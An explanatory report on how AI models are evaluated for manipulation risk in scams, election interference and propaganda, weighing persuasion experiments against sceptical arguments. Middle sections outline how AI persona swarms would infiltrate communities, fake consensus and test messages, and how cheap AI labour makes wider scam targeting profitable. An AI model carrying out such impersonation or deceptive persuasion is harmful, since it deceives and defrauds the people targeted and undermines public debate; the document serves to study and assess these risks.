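# Evaluating AI for manipulation risks: scams, election interference and propaganda

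## What AI-enabled manipulation is and how its effects are measured

AI-enabled manipulation is the use of an AI model to change what people believe or do by weakening or getting around their reasoning. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write and hold conversations, and which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Someone could use one to talk a stranger out of their savings, discourage people from voting, or push a government's line in online discussion. These are all misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses the model to do harm. Whether a model might start manipulating people by itself is a separate concern. The companies that build the models, public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and university researchers now run experiments on how much a model can change what the people it talks to believe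 or do, but the results, which look precise, are easy to misread.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sets out definitions that researchers at Google DeepMind have since used in their testing. It defines persuasion as influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion works through evidence and sound argument. Persuasion becomes manipulation when it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents the facts, in a way that damages the person's ability to decide. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, since a threat of violence leaves the target no real option to refuse.

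A fitness coach could do all of these. Telling a client about the proven health benefits of exercise is rational persuasion. Shaming the client about their body is manipulation, even if the coach never says anything false. Inventing a medical study to sell a supplement is deception, and threatening to publish the client's private photographs unless they renew their membership is coercion. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a coach who mixes health evidence with body shaming, and concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice" because one conversation often contains both.

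The shaming coach also raises a dispute about the definition. El-Sayed and colleagues describe manipulation as covert, but people usually notice when they are being shamed. To cover such cases, they count both tactics that work below a person's awareness and tactics that stir up an emotion the person notices but that runs against their better judgement. They also acknowledge an argument that manipulation need not be hidden. I expect this dispute to matter little for misuse, because a caller who says that your account will be frozen within the hour is manipulating you whether or not you notice that you are frightened.

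Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) adopted these definitions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports an experiment with 10,101 people. They define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and manipulation as the harmful part of it. They call their main measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because a participant who changed their mind may have been responding to honest arguments, manipulative ones, or both. In most experiments in the field, a model can likewise score high on persuasion without manipulating anyone.

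Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage to a person's reasoning, and on this account it occurs every time someone manipulates, even if the target ends up no worse off. Outcome harm is the damaging belief or act that follows. A man who is frightened by a fake bank official on the phone but then hangs up has suffered only process harm. Honest persuasion can also lead to a harmful outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is convinced by good arguments to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it.

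Akbulut and colleagues use a separate proxy for each kind of harm. For process harm, they measure propensity, or how often the model uses manipulative tactics. For outcome harm, they measure efficacy, or how much people's beliefs or actions change compared with a control group. Both proxies are imperfect. Their list of eight tactics includes appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency, but omits cherry-picking, which is in the longer list by El-Sayed and colleagues. A model that produced propaganda using only accurate but selected facts could therefore score zero on propensity.

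### Scams, election interference and propaganda

The three routes to misuse differ in who acts, whom they target and what they are trying to get.

| Route | Who acts | Who is the target | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | Criminals, alone or in organised groups | A person with money, or with access to it | A payment, or a password that leads to one |
| Election interference | Foreign governments, or domestic groups that hide their involvement | Voters in a particular contest | A changed vote, or an opponent's supporter who stays at home |
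| Propaganda | States, parties and movements, often through an influence operation (a coordinated and usually covert campaign) | A whole public, or a section of it | A shifted climate of opinion |

A scammer needs a large effect on only a few people. Election interference can succeed with a small effect on each voter, but it must influence many voters, in the right places, before a fixed date. Propaganda has no deadline or clear endpoint, so even the people running the campaign may not know whether it worked. These categories overlap, since a false story about a candidate can serve both an election operation and a longer propaganda effort.

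Most persuasion experiments put one person in a text chat with one model. This setup is reasonably close to a scam conducted by message, but it represents propaganda poorly, because much propaganda consists of posts, articles and videos that nobody replies to. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study, which tests the model as the manipulator but not as a tool people use to produce material for influence campaigns.

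### The chain from skill to harm

For a persuasive model to cause harm through misuse, several things have to happen in order:

1. An actor chooses to use the model, presumably because it offers some uplift, meaning that it does the job better or more cheaply than the tools already available.
2. The model complies, and the developer's safeguards (training, filters and account monitoring) fail to stop it.
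3. The message reaches the target, or the target agrees to hold a conversation.
4. The message moves the target.
5. The change lasts until it matters.
6. The target acts on it, and the act does damage.

A persuasion test measures whether a message changes what the target thinks or does. Researchers handle every earlier step themselves, including choosing the model, writing its instructions and paying people to complete the conversation. Some follow up weeks later to see how much of the change has lasted. A few record acts such as signing a petition or giving away part of a bonus. These acts are deliberately mild because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, research ethics does not allow experimenters to cause real harm. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the same study, King (2026) warns that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily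 predict behaviour outside it.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) illustrate how much the unmeasured links can matter in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They use a two-step version of the chain from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter has to receive a message before accepting it. To test how hard it is to get people to receive a message, they bought advertisements on Meta offering people $1 to chat with a bot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

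In a separate survey experiment with paid participants, a chat with the bot raised support for giving undocumented immigrants the cheaper college tuition that state residents pay. Support was about 13 percentage points higher straight afterwards and still about 5 points higher five weeks later. If the people who came through the advertisement responded just as strongly, their 73 conversations would produce three or four lasting changes of mind among the more than 8,000 people who saw the offer.

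That experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and more persuasive models have appeared since. But a more persuasive model does not by itself get more people to click on an advertisement. Reaching people would be easier for an actor who controlled a chatbot they already consult, and a scammer can profit from a very low response rate if each victim pays enough.

### How to read the results

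*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the usual design. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated the statement again. A control group instead chatted with ChatGPT about something neutral and non-political. People's answers drift a little when they are asked the same question twice, and the control group shows how much. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, so the groups start out alike on average and the researchers can attribute a difference between them at the end to the persuasion.

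The size of an effect depends on what the comparison group did. In this experiment, the same AI conversations moved people roughly 13 points further than neutral chat and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group one-sided information cards to read, so their results show what a conversation with the model adds to reading. This is a higher bar than comparison with no message. For questions of misuse, comparison with existing tools is usually more useful because it bears on uplift. For example, Chen and colleagues' chatbot clearly beat an unrelated video, but did no better than a three-minute film of a teacher explaining his own reasons for supporting the policy.

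Measuring change directly also matters. Some developers have instead asked raters how persuasive a message seems. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed its o1 model in 2024, because earlier research found that perceived persuasiveness rarely matches the real effect.

Many of the better studies are preregistered. According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (2020), researchers must fix their design and analysis in advance, post the plan where others can find it before they see any outcomes, and report every analysis they planned. This makes it much harder to analyze the data in many ways and publish only the analysis that worked, but it doesn't make the study's setting more realistic.

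An effect reported in percentage points can be a difference between average ratings on a 0–100 scale or between the shares of people who agree or act. A 10-point rise in the average rating could mean that everyone moved from 30 to 40, so nobody changed sides, or that one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 while the rest did not move. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore report side-switching separately. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

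Other results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. An effect of 0.15 standard deviations means that the average moved by 15% of that spread. If the standard deviation on a 0–100 scale were 30 points, this would be a shift of 4.5 points. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of unit. In the second of its two experiments, a conversation with an AI model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, and raised support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations.

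In these experiments, the researchers found no correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing, either across 15 combinations of model and conversation type or across eight persuasion strategies. A correlation over only eight strategies is weak evidence, so I would put more weight on one specific result. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies at raising support and the worst of the eight at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

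Odds ratios are the easiest effect measure to misread. The odds of an act are the number of people who do it divided by the number who don't. Suppose that 30 of 100 people act after talking to a model, and 20 of 100 act in the control group. The model group then has 50% more people who act (30 instead of 20), a difference of 10 percentage points. The odds are 30/70 and 20/80, and the odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or about 1.7, which readers can mistake for 70% more people acting.

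The odds ratio exaggerates more as the act becomes more common. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* (Gallis and Turner, 2019) gives the example of a malaria trial in which 73.8% of patients got tested when offered a subsidy and 51% did without one. The odds ratio is 2.7, although the subsidised patients were only 1.45 times as likely to get tested. When fewer than about 10% of people act, the odds ratio is close to the plain ratio of the two percentages, but either one can make a tiny difference look big. If 3 people in 1,000 act instead of 2, for example, both ratios are about 1.5.

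In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given some personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing with it more were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 161%, and it does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% more people. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these details was the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% for an even match. In a simpler analysis, its advantage was 0.36 points on a five-point scale.

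None of these units is a count of votes, even when researchers convert them into one. Chen and colleagues calculate that having a chatbot talk to all of the roughly 110,000 American users of Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies, would yield 5,500 "net new votes". They multiplied 110,000 by the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks. This assumes that the chatbot would work as well in a campaign as it did in the survey, which they admit may be generous. When they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video advertisement's survey effect would carry over to the real world, the median guess was about 14%. The calculation also counts each person persuaded to support cheaper tuition for undocumented immigrants as a vote gained, although many people vote for a party whose position on tuition they disagree with.

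## The case for treating persuasive AI as a serious misuse threat

The case for serious concern rests on skill and cost. In text conversation, the best AI models now persuade better than skilled people and cost far less than a person's wages. The concern about cost came first, and it would remain even if models were only average at persuasion.

### From GPT-2 to superhuman persuasion

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. It held back the largest for nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive posts. OpenAI also thought GPT-2 might make disinformation campaigns cheaper, though it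 was unsure how to describe that risk.

During those nine months, OpenAI watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no actual misuse, and the people talking about it had little technical skill. This was only mildly reassuring, because the groups with the most resources and motivation, such as states, do not plan in public forums. Solaiman and colleagues also expected someone to eventually build an easy-to-use tool for producing text at scale, which would let people without technical skill misuse the technology. They called this "a substantial threat" whose timing was hard to predict.

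Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest early statement of this worry in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, drawing on a 2021 workshop of 30 experts. They expected cheaper text to bring more actors into propaganda, including firms that run campaigns for hire, and to help propagandists who knew little of their target's language or culture write more convincingly. They also expected campaigns to become harder to detect, because investigators often find them through copied and pasted text, and a model can word every post differently. They foresaw chatbots that would try to persuade targets one at a time. They were highly confident that propagandists would find language models useful, but they listed the arrival of easy-to-use public tools among the unknowns, even though ChatGPT had come out two months before they published.

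In an October 2023 post, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence. He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes", but did not say who would use the capability or for what. According to the summary of an interview in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he worried more about accidental persuasion by AI, which is a different concern from misuse, than about intentional takeover.

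### Warnings from experts and officials

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, makes the case cautiously. It finds that models are often at least as persuasive as non-experts in experiments, and that criminals and political actors have already tried to use them for manipulation. It also gives three reasons to expect more persuasive models: those trained with more computing power persuade better, developers can train a model directly on whether it convinced people, and users may come to rely on AI for advice. But the review finds little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or that it works better there than human manipulation. It concludes that the risks could rise sharply or level off. A few months after the review came out in February 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published their finding that models beat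 elite debaters and professional canvassers, so the review's comparison with non-experts now understates what models can do.

In *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Bentzen (2025) writes that influence campaigns made with AI are "more persuasive and difficult to detect than in the past". She cites the EU's diplomatic service, which judged that AI makes such campaigns easier and cheaper. Her examples include fake audio of a Slovak opposition leader that circulated shortly before the country's 2023 election. Such examples show that people are using the technology, but not how many voters it influenced. Bentzen also reports that in the 2024 elections, fakes made with conventional editing still outnumbered those made with AI.

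American warnings about foreign influence increased before the November 2026 midterm elections. In September, *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (NV, 2026) cited a *New York Times* report that Russia had begun new influence operations, some using AI-generated disinformation. In October, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) quoted Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, as saying that AI tools could help foreign actors "plan their operations, identify audiences to target" and make their interference more effective. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a week later Warner and Representative Jim Himes described Russian disinformation and more targeted Chinese efforts to reporters.

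Part of the American worry was that the country's defences had weakened. The Trump administration had dismantled the FBI's task force on foreign influence and a similar centre in the intelligence services, saying they curtailed free speech. "As the capabilities have ramped up, we have ramped down," Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, told Drozdiak.

These warnings are good evidence of intent, since intelligence agencies can see things researchers cannot, but much weaker evidence of effect. Drozdiak's sources spoke anonymously about nonpublic analysis, and it was unclear in mid-October whether foreign actors were yet using AI to plan operations against the midterms.

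### The argument as premises

The holders of this view rarely set out their whole argument in one place, but it comes to something like this:

1. AI models persuade as well as skilled people, or better.
2. A shortage of skilled human time used to limit scams and propaganda.
3. One model can hold thousands of conversations at once.
4. The people it talks to cannot tell its true claims from its false ones.
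5. Bad actors can obtain capable models.

If these premises are all true, we should expect many more attempts at manipulation, each at least as convincing as before, and some aimed at people nobody would previously have spent time on. Every premise is testable, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Experiments strongly support the claim about skill, at least for text conversations with paid participants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week, so there is little doubt that a model can hold thousands of conversations at once, but this doesn't mean that thousands of targets will agree to talk.

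The claim about truth and falsehood rests largely on the experiments with debaters and canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' factual claims and compared the results with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation was 0.05, close to zero. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. However, these people were discussing public policy in a paid study, and believing a false statistic would not have harmed them. Someone about to transfer their savings has more reason to check, though a scammer will try to prevent that, for instance by inventing a deadline.

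OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported Russian and Iranian operators using their models, as Drozdiak describes. The companies detected these users, and Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disabled accounts producing material for Russian state media. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so there is no account to disable. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which small open-weight models running on ordinary hardware cut the time and cost of writing short political posts in the voice of an invented person. Nobody has yet tested such models in a real coordinated campaign.

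The shortage of human time is the hardest premise to test, because it is a claim about why past scams and campaigns were not larger. Hackenburg and colleagues refer to a "historical bottleneck of limited human workers". But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distributing content often costs more than producing it. Where that is true, AI removes a cost that was not the main obstacle. Much of the disagreement about misuse is about whether the cost of production or distribution was holding bad actors back, and the answer probably differs between scams and propaganda.

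### Why cheaper labour matters even without better persuasion

AI can make a fraud profitable by lowering its cost, even if the model is no more convincing than the person it replaces. As an invented example, suppose that a fraud attempt succeeds once in 1,000 tries and brings in $2,000 when it does, so each try earns $2 on average. If a try takes $5 of human time, the fraud loses $3 per try. If a model does the talking for 10 cents, the fraud makes $1.90 per try. Doubling the success rate at the old cost would still lose $1 per try, because each try would earn $4 and cost $5.

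A target is worth contacting when the chance of success multiplied by the likely takings exceeds the cost of an attempt. If the likely takings are $2,000 and an attempt costs $5, the target must have at least a 1-in-400 chance of falling for the fraud. At 10 cents an attempt, a chance of 1 in 20,000 is enough. Cheap labour also makes poorer people worth targeting. If the chance of success is 1 in 1,000, the takings have to exceed $5,000 at $5 an attempt, but only $100 at 10 cents.

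This can multiply the number of victims. Suppose a scammer can tell trusting people from wary ones in a population of a million, each with $2,000 to lose (these figures are also invented). The 10,000 trusting people each have a 1-in-200 chance of falling for the scam, and the 990,000 wary people each have a 1-in-5,000 chance.

| | Value of a try | At $5 a try | At 10 cents a try |
|---|---|---|---|
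| 10,000 trusting people | $10 | Worth contacting: 50 victims | Worth contacting: 50 victims |
| 990,000 wary people | $0.40 | Not worth contacting | Worth contacting: 198 victims |
| Total victims | | 50 | 248 |

The number of victims rises about fivefold, even though nobody has become easier to persuade. A test showing that a model is no more persuasive than an average human scammer would miss this increase.

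Skilled conversation is expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues paid elite debaters £30 an hour before bonuses, and conversations in the experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes, so each cost about £7 in basic pay. Criminals can presumably hire cheaper workers, but those workers would be less skilled.

The arithmetic leaves out some costs and assumes a constant success rate. A scammer must also pay for contact details, for accounts that get past spam filters, and for ways to move the money. If these cost $3 per attempt, the fraud in the first example would lose money even if the conversation were free. The success rate might also fall, because people who receive ten times as many approaches may become more suspicious of all of them. AI should help scammers most with frauds that need long conversations, because sending a million identical emails was already cheap.

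Propaganda has no revenue to enter in the formula, but cost can matter in a similar way. A government that already employs hundreds of people to post online may gain only some efficiency from AI, but a small faction that could never have hired them can now run a campaign. For this reason, Goldstein and colleagues expected a wider range of propagandists.

### Swarms of AI personas

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) presents the most far-reaching version of the concern about AI propaganda. It describes swarms of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they say. One operator could run thousands of these agents, which adjust to people's reactions, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

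Such a swarm would first map a social network to find communities open to its message, then place personas in them that use the local slang and post at irregular hours. The personas would test many versions of a message and spread the ones that got the best response. Because they need no rest, they could stay for months or years and slowly shift a community's conversation.

Schroeder and colleagues see "synthetic consensus" as the main danger. People judge what to believe partly by what others around them seem to believe, and give more weight to agreement between people who appear independent. A swarm could fake that agreement without any single post being very persuasive, so we would learn little about the danger from one-to-one experiments.

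Schroeder and colleagues contrast this with Russia's human-run operation on Twitter in 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. They use it to illustrate the limits of human labour, which AI could help overcome. A less alarming reading is that the operation struggled to reach people, and AI personas need followers too. The threat then depends mainly on whether agents can win followers by fitting into communities, which is so far only a projection. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms conditional, and note that platforms would have a commercial reason to step in if fake accounts drove users away.

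By October 2026 there was still "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, according to Schroeder and colleagues' later paper on Africa. They expect mixed operations first, with people supplying strategy and local knowledge while models supply volume and translation. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, but they include many of the journalists, politicians and civil servants who set the terms of national debate. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm can have an effect without reaching most of the public if these people mistake a manufactured online consensus for public opinion.

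### Who gains persuasive power

The last concern is that persuasive power will concentrate in a few hands, and Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Actors that are already powerful, such as governments, large companies and well-funded campaigns, may be best able to obtain and deploy the strongest models. They could then replace their professional persuaders with more persuasive models. Power could also flow to the companies that build the models. Even if every campaign had equal access, a developer could favor one side by deciding which positions its model will argue for.

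Persuasive AI may be a threat both because bad actors can easily obtain capable models and because a better model gives its user an advantage over rivals. These worries seem to conflict, since a model everyone can have gives no one a special advantage, but both can be true because scammers and political campaigns need different things. A scammer needs a model good enough to deceive someone, and an older or freely downloadable one may do. A political campaign competes with another campaign, so it gains from having a better model than its rival, even if both are very good.

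Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that cheap, skilled persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer organisations that can afford professional staff. Lower labour costs could benefit good causes as well as fraudsters. The gains may still be uneven. Schroeder and colleagues argue in *Science* that well-meaning groups could not answer malicious swarms with swarms of their own, because their ethics rule out impersonation and deception, and because social media often rewards outrage over civil argument. This objection is strongest for covert campaigns on social media and much weaker for a charity whose chatbot openly asks for donations and tells the truth about where the money goes.

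## The case that persuasion scores overstate the threat

The leading sceptics accept that AI models can change people's minds in experiments, and some helped run those experiments. Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics (LSE) co-wrote *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which reports the contests against debaters and canvassers. Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, worked on the chatbot study by Chen and colleagues. Felix Simon, who researches the social effects of AI at Oxford, also accepts these results, and calls persuasiveness "the 'easy' part" in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026).

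Skeptics doubt the other links between persuasive skill and harm. Their four main arguments are independent, and each applies much better to some kinds of misuse than to others.

### Attention is scarce

A model can persuade only people who read what it writes. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) call this limit "the main bottleneck" for AI misinformation. Voters already receive more political messages than they can take in, and those messages also compete with entertainment. AI makes it cheaper to write a different message for every voter, but the sender still has to pay a platform to deliver it. Most people also get their news from a few sources they trust, so a false story from an unknown account may have little influence even on those who see it.

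Experimenters avoid this problem by paying people to take part. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), a blog post on the 2026 midterm elections, calls the result "easy-mode persuasion". LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that Tappin and his co-authors made a similar point about their own earlier experiments. Their chatbots persuaded best in long exchanges full of information, which may be the hardest kind to get people to have in real life.

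Figures from the midterms show how hard it is to draw voters into long conversations with AI models. Dozens of campaigns used models to text with voters. Usually a person wrote the first text and the model took over if the voter replied. One firm that sells this service told NPR (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*) that 5–10% of people reply and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which is 5 to 20 long conversations for every 1,000 people. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that 1.7% of another campaign's targets replied and 10–20% of those stayed for an hour or more, which is two or three people in every 1,000. The response to Chen and colleagues' advertisement on Meta was similarly low.

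People may also resent being approached by a machine. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge a description of a campaign contacting voters. In both countries, people who read about a chatbot rather than a human campaigner found the contact less acceptable, saw it as more of a threat to their freedom to decide, and thought less of the organisation behind it. But the researchers found no consistent effect on willingness to take part, the measure that matters most for reach. The descriptions also stated that the campaigner was an AI, which a covert operator would hide.

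The best reply is that people already bring their questions to AI assistants, so nobody has to lure them into a conversation. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news or information, but that figure is probably outdated. Chen and colleagues thought the threat was small in 2025 but expected it to grow as more people used chatbots. This reply is strongest if the manipulator controls the assistant, as a government or a developer might. An outsider cannot easily get into someone's conversation with ChatGPT, and Simon and Altay note that no AI company had said it would sell political groups that kind of access.

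Fraud has to be considered separately because a fraudster needs only a few victims. Suppose a criminal gets the same response rate as the firm that spoke to NPR, with 2.5 million texts leading to 25,000 conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 ends in a $2,000 payment. The criminal would make $50,000 from 25 victims, before costs. A political campaign that changed 25 votes with the same effort would almost certainly have wasted its money. Scarce attention is therefore a strong reason to think persuasion scores overstate the threat to elections, but a weak reason to think they overstate the threat from scams. Propaganda falls somewhere between the two, because posts need readers but not replies.

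### False content was never in short supply

Simon and Altay first made the second argument in 2023 with Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They argued that flooding the internet with AI-generated falsehoods will matter only if people already wanted more falsehoods than they could find. Simon and Altay think people could already find plenty. They quote a review by Budak and colleagues, which found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low and "concentrated among a narrow fringe" who are strongly motivated to look for it. People who dislike vaccines, for example, are much more likely than others to visit anti-vaccine websites.

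Better fakes may not help propagandists much either. They can take a real photograph out of context, slow down a video or simply lie, and these crude methods are good enough for an audience that already likes the story. For everyone else, the source matters more than the picture quality, and AI cannot easily supply a trusted source's reputation. Simon and Altay, for example, expect a poor smartphone video shared by the BBC to have far more impact than a polished one shared by an ordinary social media user.

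This argument draws on a view of human psychology that Mercier set out in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). The careers charity 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with him, summarised his view as being that people are good at working out whom to trust, and are too hard to influence rather than too easy. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, people were good at spotting false news, and they more often doubted true news than believed false news.

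This seems to conflict with the experiments on debaters and canvassers, where whether people felt lied to had almost no relation to how accurate their partner's claims were, but the tasks are different. Someone judging a news story can ask whether it sounds plausible and who published it. Neither question helps much with an invented but reasonable-sounding statistic about housing policy, which most people can't check during a conversation.

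*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) is the more direct reply. The paper accepts that people are not gullible and respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, which might give the truth an advantage. Simon and Altay describe some earlier evidence for this, a study in which talking to a model made people less likely to believe false conspiracy theories but did not weaken their belief in true ones, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. They left open whether a model needs the truth on its side to persuade. The newer result suggests that it does not. However, the result concerns what happens inside a conversation, and does not show that people outside the fringe would look for a chatbot that promotes conspiracy theories.

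The argument that demand is limited works well for false stories spread through posts and articles, whether for an election or as propaganda. Simon and Altay allow an exception for subjects with little available information, where a false story faces less competition. The argument is also weaker against the "synthetic consensus" that Schroeder and colleagues fear, because a swarm of fake personas adds apparent supporters rather than new falsehoods, and convincing supporters are harder to get than false stories.

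The argument that people who want misinformation can already find plenty online has almost no bearing on fraud. A person who gets a message from a fake bank official was not looking for misinformation. The scammer also needs a lie that fits that person's bank, job or family, and lies that specific are not already available online.

### Campaigns change few votes

American political groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 elections, yet good studies of political persuasion usually find very small effects. In 2017 Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, then added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero.

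Later studies were large enough to detect smaller effects. In one that Simon and Altay describe, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months but changed turnout only slightly. In another, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates.

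Simon and Altay's explanation is that most voters have been loyal to a party since early in life and judge new information by that loyalty. Even when people accept a correction to a false belief, they rarely change their vote. Repetition does not reliably persuade them either, which matters for propaganda. When researchers repeatedly showed people false statements by Donald Trump, Republicans came to believe them more and Democrats less.

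Rival campaigns also cancel out some of each other's work, so if AI improves both sides' canvassing equally, the election result may hardly change. The field experiments mostly measure what happens when one side contacts a voter who is already hearing from both, not what would happen if only one side could campaign. Removing everyone's advertisements could likewise leave the result unchanged because the two sides' advertisements had been offsetting each other. These studies are therefore most reassuring where opponents have similar tools.

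Tadepalli sees further evidence in the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans, who spent about 90% of that, lost heavily. If the advertisements had worked, he argues, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because the advertisements were not conversations and polls can miss by that much for many reasons. An error of four points could also easily hide an effect of half a point.

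One reply is that small effects can decide close elections. In a hypothetical contest with 200,000 voters, if 1% have a long conversation with a chatbot and 5% of those switch candidates, 100 votes change. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 200. This would overturn a lead of 150 votes but not one of 500. The arithmetic is correct, but an interfering government would have to know in advance which contest would be that close, or pay to cover many that were not.

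Another objection to this case is that the past record comes from older tools, such as television advertisements, which cannot answer a voter's objections. Simon describes experiments during elections in the US, Canada and Poland in which conversations with AI changed people's preferences between candidates more than traditional video advertisements do. Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments also show that a conversation can change what people do as well as what they think, although signing a petition is much easier than abandoning a party.

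In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, with real 30- to 60-second advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot and the advertisements raised the share of people who supported the policy by almost exactly the same amount. On the finer five-point scale, the advertisements did slightly better.

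People may also resist an AI less than they would a human campaigner. In the experiments in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), everyone talked to an AI model, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. But the effect may be limited to opinions that people hold lightly. One of Tomaino's topics was whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and when Chen and colleagues' chatbot argued about immigration, it made no difference whether it called itself a human or an AI.

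These arguments apply mainly to elections and, to a lesser extent, to propaganda. Scammers don't have to overcome party loyalty, and they face no rival campaign, except perhaps warnings from the victim's bank.

### Bad actors mostly use AI for something else

The last argument is that conversational persuasion is the wrong thing to test, because propagandists mostly use AI to translate, draft posts and make images. The known cases largely fit this description. In the midterms, the largest reported spending was on advertisements. According to the University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?*, developers' reports describe attempts to produce political content at scale. OpenAI's first report on influence operations covered five, none of which, Tadepalli notes, scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads to real audiences. Many operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their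 own posts because they were getting none from other people.

If propagandists seldom hold the kind of conversation that persuasion tests measure, a high score may exaggerate the danger. But a low score wouldn't be reassuring either, because a model could be a mediocre debater and still save a foreign propagandist a lot of time on translation, which a test of debating skill would miss. This is a reason to distrust the score as a guide to propaganda, but it doesn't show that the threat is small.

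In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) gives more weight to the absence of real-world impact than to the experiments. Linch's best guess is that AI falls between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and winning attention. Linch also notes that the canvassers in the donation experiment were competing for fractions of a pound, so the results may not be a good guide to larger gifts.

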